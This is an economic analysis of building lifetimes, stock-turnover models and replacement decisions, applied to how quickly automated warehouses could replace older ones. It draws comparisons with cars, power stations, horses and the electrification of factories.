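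Homes are older than warehouses and are ageing quickly. The US had 145.3 million homes in 2023, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association's *2023 Housing Stock by Year Built and Building Type*. The median age of owner-occupied homes rose from 31 years in 2005 to 42 in 2024, according to *Almost Half of the Owner-Occupied Homes Built Before 1980* (2026), from the builders' trade association NAHB. Homes built from 2020 to 2024 made up only 4% of the owner-occupied stock, and those built before 1970 made up 34% (NAHB 2026). NAHB attributes the ageing to too little construction. Its members want more construction, but the ages come from Census Bureau data. Including rented homes, the typical US home dates from 1980, according to Social Explorer's *Median Age of US Housing Stock Shines Light on Home Affordability*.

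Very old homes cost little to keep in use compared with the cost of a new house, which is much of why an 80-year service life for homes seems reasonable. Using a 2021 survey, the Census Bureau's *Buying an Older Home?* reports that about 17% of owned homes dated from before 1950, and that their owners spent a median of $1,800 a year on upkeep and improvements.

The evidence on farm buildings is thin. The 2007 Census of Agriculture asked farmers whether they had a barn built before 1960, and roughly three in ten did. This shows how long barns last but not how much of the work happens in them, since a farmer may keep hay in an old barn and house the animals in a newer shed. US tax law sets a depreciation period of 20 years for general farm buildings but only 10 for single-purpose livestock buildings and greenhouses, which are closer to what an automated farm would use.

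### Europe, Japan and China

Most European buildings last a long time. The European Commission wrote in 2020 that 85% of the EU's buildings dated from before 2001 and that 85% to 95% of existing buildings would still be standing in 2050. Yet a 2016 survey of statistical agencies by the EU's statistics office and the OECD found that US agencies assume slower depreciation than most others, including European ones. Depreciation rates are therefore a bad way to compare how long buildings last in different countries. Dutch statisticians, who tracked what manufacturers owned and discarded, also found that the same kind of asset lasted considerably longer in some industries than in others.

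Japan replaces its homes much sooner than the US or Britain. Its land ministry has put the average age of demolished homes at between 30 and 40 years, compared with about 55 in the US and nearly 80 in Britain. These averages exaggerate the difference, because Japan rebuilt most of its cities after 1945 and so had few old houses to demolish. But the difference is partly real, because Japanese buyers and lenders have long treated a wooden house as worth almost nothing after twenty-odd years. That is close to its tax life of 22 years, and a tax life can affect a building's economic life if enough people use it to set prices. Stricter earthquake rules in 1981 gave owners another reason to rebuild.

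China's buildings have probably had the shortest lives of all. In 2010 Qiu Baoxing, then a vice-minister for housing, said that new Chinese buildings last 25 to 30 years on average, although they are usually designed to last 50. His figure is weak evidence about factories, because it comes from an official's remark and covers buildings of every kind. Much of the demolition happened because cities were growing so fast that recent buildings became too small for their sites.

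### Why buildings come down

Wear explains only a minority of demolitions, at least in the best-known North American survey. Jennifer O'Connor, of the Canadian wood-research institute Forintek, collected the reasons for 227 demolitions in Minneapolis and St. Paul between 2000 and 2003. In about a third of cases the area was being redeveloped, and in over a fifth the building no longer suited the owner's intended use. Slightly under a third of the buildings were demolished because of their physical condition. Most of those had been poorly maintained, and only a handful had structural failures.

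Even the share O'Connor attributed to physical condition may overstate wear. An owner who expects to demolish a building in ten years has little reason to fix the roof, so neglect can result from a decision to replace a building as well as cause it. She also found that many of the steel and concrete buildings were demolished before they were 50, while the wooden ones were generally older, so the stronger materials did not make buildings last longer. Forintek worked for the wood industry and would have welcomed that finding, and the survey covered only one metropolitan area. Still, the reasons owners gave are what we would expect if buildings are mostly demolished for economic reasons.

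Land is the most important of those causes. A building survives as long as it is worth more than the cleared site would be, minus the cost of demolition. In a 2007 study of Chicago and its suburbs, Richard Dye and Daniel McMillen found that small, old houses near public transport and in traditional town centres were the most likely to be demolished. A similar house in a less popular suburb might stand for decades more. CBRE expects a similar pattern among ageing warehouses in the older markets, where sites close to customers are valuable for fast delivery.

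Where land is cheap, an outdated building usually finds a less demanding tenant. In *Three Experts on the Future of U.S. Manufacturing* (Krygiel, 2025), the developer Robert Smietana says that firms needing 10,000 to 30,000 square feet lease old buildings with low ceilings and cramped layouts because most new ones are too large. Steve Schnur, of another development company, said that much of the empty space was in buildings that are "borderline functionally obsolete". When a building loses value because something better exists, the result is low rent and vacancy long before demolition. A new kind of warehouse could therefore take most of the business from old ones while hardly changing how long they stand.

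Some assets are replaced all at once. When telephone companies adopted optical fibre, they replaced whole copper networks that still worked, and the value of the copper quickly collapsed. Service lives estimated from the years before fibre would have been much too long for these networks.

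## How fast a stock of buildings turns over

How quickly a new kind of building can spread depends on how long buildings last, how much owners build, and how old their existing buildings are. A stock-turnover model combines these factors by tracking retirements and additions year by year. Energy researchers use such models to forecast how fast cleaner cars and power stations will replace older ones, and the same method can quantify premise 2.

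### The basic calculation

Suppose that every building standing today is of an old kind and every building from now on is of a new kind. Each year owners retire a fixed share *d* of all buildings, whatever their age, while the total stock grows at a rate *g*. After *T* years, the old buildings have fallen to exp(−*dT*) of their original number, where exp is the exponential function, which gives the effect of a steady percentage change over time. Meanwhile the whole stock has grown to exp(*gT*) times its original size. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the stock that is still old:

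old share = exp(−(*d* + *g*)*T*)

This share falls to half after 0.693/(*d* + *g*) years.

A retirement rate of 2.5% a year means an average life of 40 years, which is BEA's figure for warehouses. If the stock does not grow, half of it is new after about 28 years. If it grows by 1.5% a year, this takes about 17 years. At 60% a year, which only the most extreme forecasts of AI-run industry imply, it takes about one year.

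Growth reduces old buildings' share of the stock without removing them. In the 60% case, about 97% of them would still be standing when they became a minority.

The sum *d* + *g* is the floor space built in a year divided by the floor space standing, since owners have to build enough each year to replace what they retire and to provide the growth. This ratio is useful because construction is much easier to measure than demolition.

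### What the survival curve changes

Under a fixed retirement rate, a two-year-old warehouse is as likely to be demolished next year as a sixty-year-old one. The opposite extreme is to assume that every building lasts exactly 40 years. If building ages are evenly spread and the stock does not grow, owners replace one-fortieth of the original stock each year, so half is new after 20 years and all of it after 40. With a fixed rate and the same average lifetime, 37% of the original buildings remain after 40 years.

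Two stocks of buildings with the same 40-year average life can differ in how much life the standing buildings have left. If every building lasts exactly 40 years, the average standing building is 20 years old and has 20 years left. If buildings are instead retired at a fixed rate, a building of any age has 40 years left on average, because its chance of being retired in a given year doesn't depend on its age.

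Most real assets fall in between. Researchers often use a Weibull curve, in which the share of assets that survive to age *a* is exp(−(*a*/λ)^*k*). λ sets the time scale, and *k* sets how sharply the risk of retirement rises with age. When *k* is 1, the risk is constant. *Unused power surge compromises U.S. road vehicles sustainability* (2026) uses a *k* of 3.6, which means that few cars are retired early and most are retired within a decade or so of the average age. The table applies these assumptions to buildings with an average life of 40 years.

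| Assumption | Half the stock is new after | 90% is new after |
|---|---|---|
| Owners retire 2.5% a year, no growth | 28 years | 92 years |
| Owners retire 2.5% a year, 1.5% growth | 17 years | 58 years |
| Owners retire 2.5% a year, 60% growth | 1 year | 4 years |
| Every building lasts exactly 40 years, no growth | 20 years | 36 years |
| Weibull curve with *k* = 3.6, no growth | 20 years | 42 years |

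The choice of retirement curve makes a modest difference to how long it takes to replace the first half of the stock and a very large difference for the last tenth. Growth in the stock narrows the difference. With 1.5% annual growth, half the stock is new after 15 years if every building lasts exactly 40 years, and after 17 years if buildings retire at a fixed rate.

Building lifetimes probably have a longer tail than car lifetimes, since the Energy Department estimates that the median warehouse lasts 58 years and a third last at least 82. The assumed average life may also be too short. A fixed removal rate that matches the 58-year median is only about 1.2% a year. At that rate, the old buildings would remain the majority for 58 years if the stock didn't grow, and for 26 years if it grew 1.5% a year.

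### Floor space and output

New sites can account for a larger share of output than of floor space. If they handle twice as many goods per square foot as old sites, they handle half of all goods once they make up a third of the space. With 2.5% annual retirement and 1.5% annual growth, they reach that point in 10 years, whereas they take 17 years to make up half of the space.

The share of American warehousing in new buildings depends heavily on the measure. According to CBRE's *Aging Warehouse Inventory Justifies Record Development* (2022), buildings less than ten years old were 6% of all warehouses but had 18.6% of the floor space, because they were much larger. If they also handled twice as many goods per square foot as older warehouses, they would have had about 31% of the output. The doubling is an illustrative assumption based on what Walmart reports for its newest centres.

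Tenants prefer newer buildings. FacilitiesNet's *Analysis Finds Warehouses Lack Features To Handle Workload* (2018) reported that three-quarters of the warehouses with new leases in 2016 and 2017 were no more than five years old. But the older, mostly urban stock was still more than 95% occupied in 2022, because local firms cared more about being near customers and workers than about having a modern building.

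### How well the model works for cars

Cars are the best test of stock-turnover models because governments register every one. In Norway, battery-electric cars were 95.9% of new cars in 2025, according to the European Alternative Fuels Observatory's *Norway Hits 98% EV Share as Europe Enters 2026 Policy Era* (2026). But MojaNorwegia's *Electric boom in Norway* reports that they were only 32.5% of all passenger cars at the end of that year. CleanTechnica's *EVs At 98.3% Share In Norway* (2026) reports just over a million electric cars in mid-2026, a little over a third of the fleet. It also reports about 46,000 new cars of all kinds in the second quarter. At that pace, new cars would equal about 6% of the fleet each year, which limits how fast the fleet can change whatever people buy.

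The change has still been quick by the standards of buildings. Five years earlier the electric share was 12%, according to the data site Voronoi.

Möring-Martínez, Senzeybek and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the impact of fleet turnover on electric vehicle uptake in Europe*, used a model that tracks cars by vintage, the year they entered the fleet. The number of ten-year-old cars today is the number registered ten years ago multiplied by the share that survive to age ten. They estimated each country's survival curve by comparing the number of cars of each age still on the road with registrations from the matching year. For countries that import many used cars, they had to add a term for older cars that had not been bought new there.

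To test the model, they fed it the actual registrations for 2014 to 2023. Its estimate of the electric share for the EU and Norway as a whole was off by an average of only 0.11 percentage points. This test is weaker than it sounds because electric cars were still only about 2% of the fleet in 2023, and most were too new to have been scrapped in large numbers, so a poor survival curve would have added little error.

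Over longer periods, the survival curve has a large effect. The model projects that electric cars will make up 57% of the fleet in 2040. With the same sales, the share would be 20% if every country had Bulgaria's survival curve and 89% if every country had that of Luxembourg, where cars leave the fleet quickly.

Survival curves also change over time, and recent changes have mostly slowed turnover. Between 2008 and 2021, the average lifespan of cars in nine EU countries rose from 15 to 18.9 years. If lifespans had stayed at their 2008 levels, 76% of cars in those countries would be electric in 2040, compared with 64% under the 2021 curves.

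Britain's official model had the same problem. *Development of the Road Transport Fleet Turnover Model* (Wakeling, Karagianni and Murrells, 2021) compared the model's fixed survival rates with licensing records and found that older cars were lasting longer than before. The share of diesel cars still on the road at age 16 rose from 14% in 2009 to 28% in 2019. Roadside number-plate cameras also showed an older fleet than the model did. New survival rates narrowed the gap but did not close it. Fewer old heavy lorries were surviving in Britain, however, possibly because owners were selling them abroad.

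The British model also weights each vintage by how far its cars travel, because people drive older cars less. Counts of automated warehouses need the same correction when the aim is to measure output.

### Power stations and committed emissions

Committed-emissions studies estimate how much carbon dioxide existing equipment will release if owners run it for a normal lifetime. Steven Davis and colleagues introduced the idea in 2010 for all equipment that burns fossil fuels. Davis and Socolow (2014), in *Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions*, then applied it to the world's power stations for every year from 1950 to 2012. For each generator they used the year it started, its annual emissions, an assumed lifetime and, if it had closed, the year it closed.

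Assuming a 40-year life, they calculated that the generators running in 2012 would emit another 307 billion tonnes, about 22 times what power stations emitted that year. The result depended heavily on the assumed lifetime:

| Assumed life of a generator | Remaining emissions, billion tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 98 |
| 30 years | 192 |
| 40 years | 307 |
| 50 years | 439 |
| 60 years | 578 |

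The evidence for generator lifetimes came from 5,841 generators that had already closed. Their median age at closure was 37 years for gas, 35 for oil and 32 for coal. These figures probably understate how long generators last, because they leave out the ones still running. The average age of demolished houses has the same bias.

Two checks suggest that the method works fairly well. Correcting for generators that had closed early or late changed the total of 629 billion tonnes by only 7 billion in one direction and 13 billion in the other. The model's emissions for past years were within 9% of the International Energy Agency's figures for 1985 to 2011, though the gap was as large as 42% before 1975. But neither check tests a forecast. Generators built after 1972 were not yet 40 years old in 2012, so nobody could know how many would run past that age, and the comparison with past emissions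 relied on records of what owners had built and closed.

Davis and Socolow stressed that "committed" does not mean inevitable. They noted that physical failure is seldom why generators close, and that owners decide when to close them by comparing running costs, replacement costs and revenue. The model takes the lifetime as given, so it cannot show whether a better alternative would change the owners' decision.

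### Why one rate misleads for a whole economy

Economists often use a single depreciation rate for all of a country's capital. *Heterogeneous capital stocks and economic inertia in the US economy* (Chester and Jarvis, 2022) found rates between 2% and 10% a year in models of climate policy, which imply that capital turns over every 10 to 50 years.

One study estimated turnover times for 3,015 kinds of asset, using BEA data from 1947 to 2018. It divided each kind's value by its yearly depreciation, so an asset that loses 5% of its value a year has a turnover time of 20 years. The assets fell into three groups. The fastest, with an average turnover time of about 7 years, made up 30% of the total value. The middle group averaged about 51 years and made up 57%. The slowest, mostly real estate and infrastructure such as sewers, averaged about 104 years and made up 13%. These shares hardly changed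 over the 72 years, although computers and software grew enormously and heavy industrial equipment shrank.

The average turnover time, weighted by value, was 45 years. Dividing the whole country's capital by its total depreciation gave 16 years. The second figure is lower because assets that wear out quickly account for about three-quarters of all depreciation but less than a third of the capital, based on the three averages.

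If investment in the old kind of capital stops, about 16% of its value would remain after 30 years under a single 16-year turnover time, compared with about 42% under the three groups. Chester and Jarvis concluded that a model needs at least three groups to describe such a change. An automation forecast that uses the economy's average depreciation rate will therefore greatly overstate how fast buildings turn over.

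Even a rate for buildings alone can mislead if it measures loss of value. BEA's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts private US structures other than homes at $21.2 trillion in 2024, and *Current-Cost Depreciation of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts their yearly loss of value at $600 billion, or 2.8%. If buildings were retired at that rate, half of a stock that wasn't growing would be new after about 25 years. At 1.2%, the rate that fits the Energy Department's median lifetime for warehouses, it would take more than twice as long. Chester and Jarvis's turnover times have the same limitation because they also come from depreciation.

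### A check against American warehouses

In a 2018 study, CBRE estimated that developers would need to build 275 million square feet of warehouses a year, or 3.0% of the stock, to stop warehouses ageing. They had averaged 100 million, or 1.1%, over the previous decade. By the formula, half the space would be new after 23 years at the higher rate and after 63 years at the lower.

The formula also fits the change in the buildings' average age. If owners are equally likely to demolish old and new buildings, the average rises each year by one year minus the construction rate times the current average. Starting from 26 years with construction at 1.1%, the average should reach about 33 after a decade, close to the 34 that CBRE found.

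That decade included the slump after the 2008 financial crisis, and construction later picked up. Developers built 183 million square feet in 2017, according to FacilitiesNet, and Prologis counted 262 million in 2018, close to the amount CBRE thought necessary. By 2022, 627 million square feet were under construction. Space less than ten years old rose from 11% of the total in CBRE's 2018 study to 18.6% in 2022, which implies construction averaged about 2% of the stock a year. At that pace, half the space would be new after about 34 years.

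The two CBRE studies are not fully comparable. The average building age was 34 years in 2018 and 43 in 2022, and no group of buildings can age nine years in four. Space more than 50 years old also rose from nearly a billion square feet to 3.4 billion; the earlier figure is from MHL News' *Old US Warehouses Not Meeting Current Needs*. CBRE must have counted a larger and older set of buildings in 2022. If it had used the same set, the share of new space would probably have risen even more.

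### Two cases for automation

If automation works only in new buildings, and every new building has it, the automated share grows exactly as fast as the stock turns over. The second case assumes that the machines fit into any building and that each site gets new equipment every 15 years, about the service life that BEA assumes for warehouse handling equipment. If the age of the equipment is evenly spread, one-fifteenth of sites change over each year. The table gives the automated share of floor space in each case. The last row assumes no growth in the number of sites.

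| Case | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings only, construction at 1.1% of the stock a year | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| New buildings only, construction at 2.5% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| New buildings only, construction at 4% | 33% | 55% | 80% |
| New equipment every 15 years in every building | 67% | 100% | 100% |

If automation requires only new equipment, half the stock changes in seven and a half years, regardless of the buildings' age. The argument about building lifetimes therefore depends much more on whether the machines need a special building than on exactly how long buildings last.

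Both cases use optimistic assumptions about adoption. At most 5% of new US warehouse space gets an automated storage and retrieval system (AS/RS), and if that never changed, new construction would never raise the share of all space with one above 5%. If half of new buildings were automated, the table's figures for new buildings would halve. The equipment case requires suitable machines to exist in the first year and their makers to supply a fifteenth of all sites every year from then on.

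Buildings that go up today without automation will also stay in the stock for a long time. Keith, Houston and Naumov (2019), in *Vehicle fleet turnover and the future of fuel economy*, found a similar effect for cars, where freezing US fuel-economy standards for new cars from 2020 to 2026 would raise the fleet's fuel use until 2040 and beyond. The effect could last much longer for warehouses, unless developers give new buildings the height, floor and power that automation will need later.

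Home heating combines the two cases. A boiler lasts perhaps 15 years and a house many times longer, so energy modellers can treat heating systems as a fast stock inside a slow one. Many households could switch to a heat pump when the boiler fails, without waiting for a new house. But in a draughty house the heat pump may need larger radiators or better insulation, which slows the switch. An old warehouse with a weak floor or too little power can slow automation in the same way.

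### What carries over from energy

The arithmetic applies to any stock of long-lived assets, and so does the warning about lifetimes. Other assumptions do not transfer so well.

Models of building turnover have to account for conversion, which car models can mostly ignore because an owner can rarely turn a petrol car into an electric one at a reasonable price. Davis and Socolow expected retrofitting to make committed emissions from buildings much more uncertain than those from power stations. The retirement rate of buildings is also harder to check, because nobody keeps a register of them as complete as the one for cars. And old cars can leave a country, as many do when Western Europeans sell them to buyers further east, while an old warehouse can only be reused where it stands.

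An electric car also does much the same job as the petrol car it replaces, but an automated site may do far more work than an old one of the same size. It can take over an old site's orders while the old building is still standing. Floor space is therefore a worse guide to output than the number of cars is to distance travelled.

Climate targets depend on even the last old power stations and cars, because emissions have to fall to nearly zero. The longest-lived assets, at the slow end of the survival curve, therefore matter a great deal for climate, but for automation they matter mainly for forecasting when every existing site will have changed.

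Most energy projections also assume that owners will keep equipment about as long as they do now. In Europe, car lifespans rose even as electric cars came onto the market, which suggests that a better alternative does not always shorten the life of what it replaces. But drivers who switch save mainly on fuel, while the owner of an automated warehouse saves on wages. The model does not include how large a saving would persuade an owner to replace a building early.

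## When owners replace a building before it wears out

Growth models of AI often take the life of capital as given, as stock-turnover models do. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect growth, sets the depreciation of capital at 6.5% a year, within a range of 0.3% to 20%. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) adds a further loss that grows as firms adopt AI, because adoption makes some of their existing capital obsolete. Premise 3, that owners will not replace sites much earlier than usual, implies that this further loss is small for buildings. The size of the loss depends on what owners gain by replacing buildings early.

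### The scrapping rule

The standard analysis comes from the economist W. E. G. Salter's 1960 book *Productivity and Technical Change*. Under its rule, a firm replaces an old site when the site's running costs, such as wages, energy and repairs, exceed the full cost of a new one. The full cost is the new site's running costs plus its capital cost, meaning interest on the money and the building's yearly loss of value. The firm counts capital cost only for the new site because it has not yet spent that money, whereas what it paid for the old site is a sunk cost, which it cannot get back by closing the site.

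The rule favours old sites, since a new warehouse can be far cheaper to run and still not be worth building. Ab. Rashid (1991), in *Costs of Production and Labour Productivity*, wrote that the cost of new equipment is what prevents its immediate general use, and that keeping old equipment means higher running costs.

Competition can enforce the rule even if an owner never does the calculation. In *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement*, Førsund and Hjalmarsson (2008) rank an industry's plants by running cost. When a firm adds a new plant, the extra output lowers the market price, and the plant with the highest running cost closes if the price no longer covers that cost. An owner who cannot repay the loans may lose a warehouse sooner, but whoever takes it over will keep it open as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

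### A worked example

Suppose an old warehouse employs 300 people at $50,000 a year each, or $15 million in total. A new one that handles the same orders needs 100 people, who cost $5 million a year, and takes $100 million to build and equip. Interest and loss of value at 10% a year would add $10 million, bringing its annual cost to $15 million as well, so the owner would save nothing by replacing the old one. If the new warehouse cost half as much to build and equip, its annual cost would be $10 million, and replacement would pay even if the old one could stand for another thirty years.

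Leaving out energy and repairs, the owner should replace the old site when

*w* × (*L*₀ − *L*₁) > *c* × *K*

where *w* is the yearly cost of a worker, *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the number of workers at the old and new sites, *K* is the cost of the new site and *c* is the yearly capital charge. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Old site, $ million a year | New site, $ million a year | Does replacement pay? |
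|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | No difference |
| New site costs $50 million | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| New site needs only 20 workers | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| Workers cost $75,000 | 22.5 | 17.5 | Yes |
| Workers cost $25,000 | 7.5 | 12.5 | No |
| Capital charge is 6% | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| Capital charge is 15% | 15 | 20 | No |

Advanced AI could weaken the financial case for replacement in some ways. If robots compete with warehouse workers, wages may fall, which would make the old site cheaper to run. Robots that can work in the old building would also cut its running costs. An investment boom could raise interest rates, making a new building more expensive to finance. But AI would strengthen the case for replacement if it made construction cheaper or let the new site run with fewer workers.

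The owner can sell the land under the old building, so it is not a sunk cost. Suppose it would sell for $30 million, land for a new site costs $10 million, and each site otherwise costs $15 million a year. At 10%, holding the land adds $3 million a year to the cost of the old site and $1 million to the cost of the new one. The old site then costs $18 million a year and the new one $16 million, so the owner should move. If the owner rebuilds on the same plot, the land cost is the same either way, but the site earns nothing during the work.

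Many firms probably demand a higher return than the scrapping rule requires. Most of the operators in L.E.K. Consulting's survey said they had insisted on recovering the money within two years. An owner who did the same would pay at most $20 million to save $10 million a year in wages, a fifth of the highest price the rule would justify.

A 10% annual charge on Walmart's planned $1.3 billion centre in Georgia is $130 million, equal to the wages of 2,600 people at $50,000 each. The centre would employ 1,000 people itself, so wage savings alone would cover the charge only if it replaced sites employing about 3,600. Walmart is adding capacity, so extra sales can cover much of the cost, but a firm with steady sales would find such a building hard to justify. At present prices, then, premise 3 looks sound for many warehouses, but it would stop holding if building costs fell enough to make replacement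 pay at many sites at once.

### Old and new machines side by side

The scrapping rule is part of a larger theory of vintage capital, in which assets from different years work side by side, each with the technology of its own time. Robert Solow's well-known 1957 model instead assumed that technical progress improves old and new machines equally. In 1960, Solow objected that this treated all progress as "something like time-and-motion study" (quoted in Greenwood and Jovanovic's *Accounting for Growth*, 2001). His newer model treated progress as embodied in new capital. Greenwood and Jovanovic point out that the best plants in an industry can be two or three times as productive as the average one, which is hard to explain if all plants share the same technology.

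*Substitution versus Fixed Production Coefficients in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Johansen, 1959) proposed that a firm can choose how many workers to combine with a new machine, but that the machine then needs the same number for the rest of its life. Edmund Phelps named such models putty-clay in 1963, because capital can be shaped like putty while a firm is planning it but is fixed like fired clay after installation. Phelps also let economic conditions determine how long machines stay in use, which Johansen had taken as given. *From Macro Growth to Disaggregated Production Studies* (Førsund and Vislie, 2011) sets out a version in which the owner scraps a machine when the wage rises to equal what each of its workers produces. Faster improvement in new machines leads to earlier scrapping.

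In these models, old plants close partly because new plants bid up the wages of workers both need. If the new plants need hardly any workers, that effect largely disappears, and old plants close mainly because prices fall.

Martinez (2021) applied the idea to robots in *Putty-Clay Automation*. In the model, each type of machine can do a fixed set of the tasks needed to make a product, and workers do the rest. If a machine does a share *a* of the tasks, output per worker is (1/(1 − *a*))^γ, where γ is greater than 1 because workers gain from specialising. Even if γ were 1, a machine that did half of the tasks would double a worker's output, and one that did 80% would raise it fivefold.

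Owners leave a machine idle when its output no longer covers the wages of the people who work with it, and scrap it when its expected earnings no longer cover its upkeep. They also keep buying old types of robot alongside new ones because the old types are cheaper to make. In *When Should Firms Invest in Old Capital?*, Jovanovic (2008) found that firms also do this when new capital is a poor substitute for old and when capital wears out quickly. For example, a firm with an old warehouse might buy another forklift for its low racks because a modern storage crane would be useless there.

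Martinez chose the model's main parameter to match the share of US income that went to workers in 1987. With that value, the most automated firm produces about 3.3 times as much per worker as the least automated firm still operating. This roughly matches the gaps that Greenwood and Jovanovic describe, though they compare the best plants with the average. When better robots arrive in the simulation, workers' share of income falls by about 6 percentage points, then recovers even more slowly as firms scrap old machines.

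The model also has solutions in which the economy changes over quickly. Martinez set them aside because they implied implausible movements in interest rates, productivity and investment. That is reasonable for explaining recent decades, but the slow change in the simulation is therefore weak evidence about how fast the economy would change after a much larger jump in technology.

The assumption of fixed abilities fits buildings better than robots. Some robots can learn new tasks through a software update, but raising a warehouse's roof takes construction work. Førsund and Hjalmarsson note that Johansen thought the best way to test the putty-clay assumption was "simply to inspect production equipment and talk with engineers and technicians". For a warehouse, that would mean asking which parts determine how many workers it needs.

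### Power stations that closed early

Coal-fired power stations are a good test of the scrapping rule because they are large and expensive and normally last for decades. Their economic life is at most about 46 years on average, according to *Implementation of Firm-Dispatchable Generation in South Africa* (2024), and the South African utility Eskom plans for 50 years.

In the United States, coal power capacity and its utilization both fell every year after 2008, according to *No COVID-19 Climate Silver Lining in the US Power Sector* (2020). The causes were cheaper natural gas, flat or falling electricity demand and state support for renewable energy. The decline continued even as the Trump administration tried to help the industry.

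By 2019, US coal plants generated about half as much electricity as in 2008 but still had about three-quarters of their earlier capacity, because owners ran many plants for fewer hours before closing them. Owners of old warehouses could likewise keep them open only for busy periods.

Cheap gas mostly closed coal plants that were already old. The US coal units that closed in 2015 were more than 50 years old on average, much older than those that stayed open. Much younger plants have closed where governments wanted coal plants shut. The Moorburg plant in Hamburg opened in 2015, and its owner, Vattenfall, stopped selling its power at the start of 2021 after winning a payment in Germany's first auction for closing coal plants.

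Contracts can also keep an uncompetitive plant open. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (2024) notes that long-term agreements to sell power protect many coal plants from cheaper renewable energy. A warehouse with a reliable tenant on a long lease has similar protection.

### Retrofit or replacement

When running costs rise, an owner might modify old equipment instead of replacing it, but replacement seems to matter more for industrial energy use. Samy Soliman's *Capital Replacement and the Demand for Clean Technology* (2026) cites evidence that new entrants in US manufacturing and power are about 30% more energy-efficient than existing firms, and that firms can do little in the short run to make installed equipment use less energy.

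Soliman compared 81 US manufacturing industries during two long rises in energy prices, which began in 1973 and around 2000. After 1973, an industry at the 75th percentile of equipment replacement speed cut its energy use per dollar of value added by 14% more than one at the 25th percentile. The two groups had followed similar trends before prices rose.

In a simulation where energy prices rise permanently by 250%, industries with long-lasting equipment take 25 years to get halfway to their new level of efficiency. This supports premise 3 because firms in the model can scrap machines whenever they like. Part of the delay, however, is the time machine makers need to develop more efficient models. Long-lasting equipment also had a limited effect on total energy use, which was 8% higher over the first 25 years than in an economy where half of all capital wore out within five years.

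The results probably understate how quickly firms would replace sites to save labour, because wages are a much larger share of most firms' costs than energy is. In the ten industries Soliman lists, energy costs ranged from 2% to 12% of value added. However, the study covers equipment, and buildings cost more to replace.

### Horses and tractors

The lifespan of horses does not explain why tractors were slow to replace them. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 14 million in 1940. A working horse lasts perhaps 15 years, so if farmers had stopped breeding and buying young horses in 1920, almost none would have been left at work by 1940. Most of the animals on farms in 1940 were born after tractors had gone on sale.

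Early tractors could pull a plough but were poor at weeding between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. Tractors that could weed spread from the mid-1920s. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri explain the slow switch from horses by the gradual improvement of tractors and by farm wages, which stayed low until about 1940. Cheap labour made horses cheaper to keep, just as it makes the old warehouse in the example worth keeping.

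*Sources of capital growth* (2023) proposes that this kind of orderly replacement is normal. It argues that carriage owners could best afford cars if their carriages lasted as long as expected, because they could then spend the money saved for a new carriage on a car. The argument is based on reasoning about saving, not data on carriages. It also fits poorly with the telephone companies that abandoned working copper networks for optical fibre. They may have done so because fibre did nearly everything copper did, whereas early tractors did only part of a horse's job.

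### Waiting for better machines

Even when replacing a building is profitable today, waiting may be more profitable. Greenwood and Jovanovic estimate that the price of US equipment fell by about 4% a year relative to consumer goods after the Second World War. Suppose the $100 million warehouse becomes cheaper at that rate. By waiting a year, the owner avoids the $10 million capital charge and saves $4 million on the price. Replacing now is therefore better than waiting only once the $10 million annual saving in wages exceeds 14% of the new warehouse's cost. That happens when the cost has fallen to about $71 million, after roughly eight years.

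If the cost falls by 20% a year instead, the owner should wait until it reaches $33 million, but that takes only about five years. Faster progress lowers the price owners should wait for, but the cost also falls to that price sooner.

Rapid progress also shortens the time a new site is likely to stay competitive. At 5% interest, the yearly charge on a building that will last 40 years is about 5.8% of its cost. If the owner expects the site to be out of date in 10 years, the charge rises to about 13%. In the example, that increase is enough to make replacement clearly not worthwhile, when it was clearly worthwhile before.

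Uncertainty about price can justify waiting even if owners don't expect the price to fall on average. Suppose a new site costs $80 million and would save $10 million a year indefinitely. At 10% interest the savings are worth $100 million, so building now gains $20 million. Next year the cost is equally likely to be $40 million or $120 million. An owner who waits gains $60 million in the first case and does not build in the second. The average gain is $30 million, worth about $27 million today, so waiting is better. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

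In Soliman's simulation, investment drops sharply after energy prices rise, partly because firms wait for the new technology to mature. An early wave of better warehouse robots could likewise delay the construction of automated sites, as firms wait for further improvements. Firms lose more by waiting, however, if competitors build first and take customers or drive down prices.

Owners can also build now a warehouse that is ready for automation and buy the most expensive machines later, since robots and storage systems are likely to improve much faster than concrete floors and steel frames. Such a building costs more than an ordinary warehouse, but the owner doesn't have to choose between waiting for the machines and being stuck with the wrong building.

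## How factories were rebuilt for electric motors

American factories took more than four decades to switch from steam to electric power, and the delay has become the standard example of a technology held back by old plant. The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in 1990 with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which used it to explain why computers had not yet visibly raised productivity. According to Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery around 1900, two decades after the light bulb. David's main explanation was that owners found it unprofitable to replace old plants that still worked, which is close to premises 2 and 3. The history also seems to support premise 1, because the full gains required a new factory layout.

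### From one engine to many motors

A typical nineteenth-century mill had a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines and up through holes in the ceiling to the next storey. Long shafts wasted power through friction, so it helped to stack the floors and keep the machines near the engine. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this didn't suit the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

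From 1883 some owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. During the 1890s firms began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group motors let a firm shut down one department without stopping the others and point the shafts in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive from one engine.

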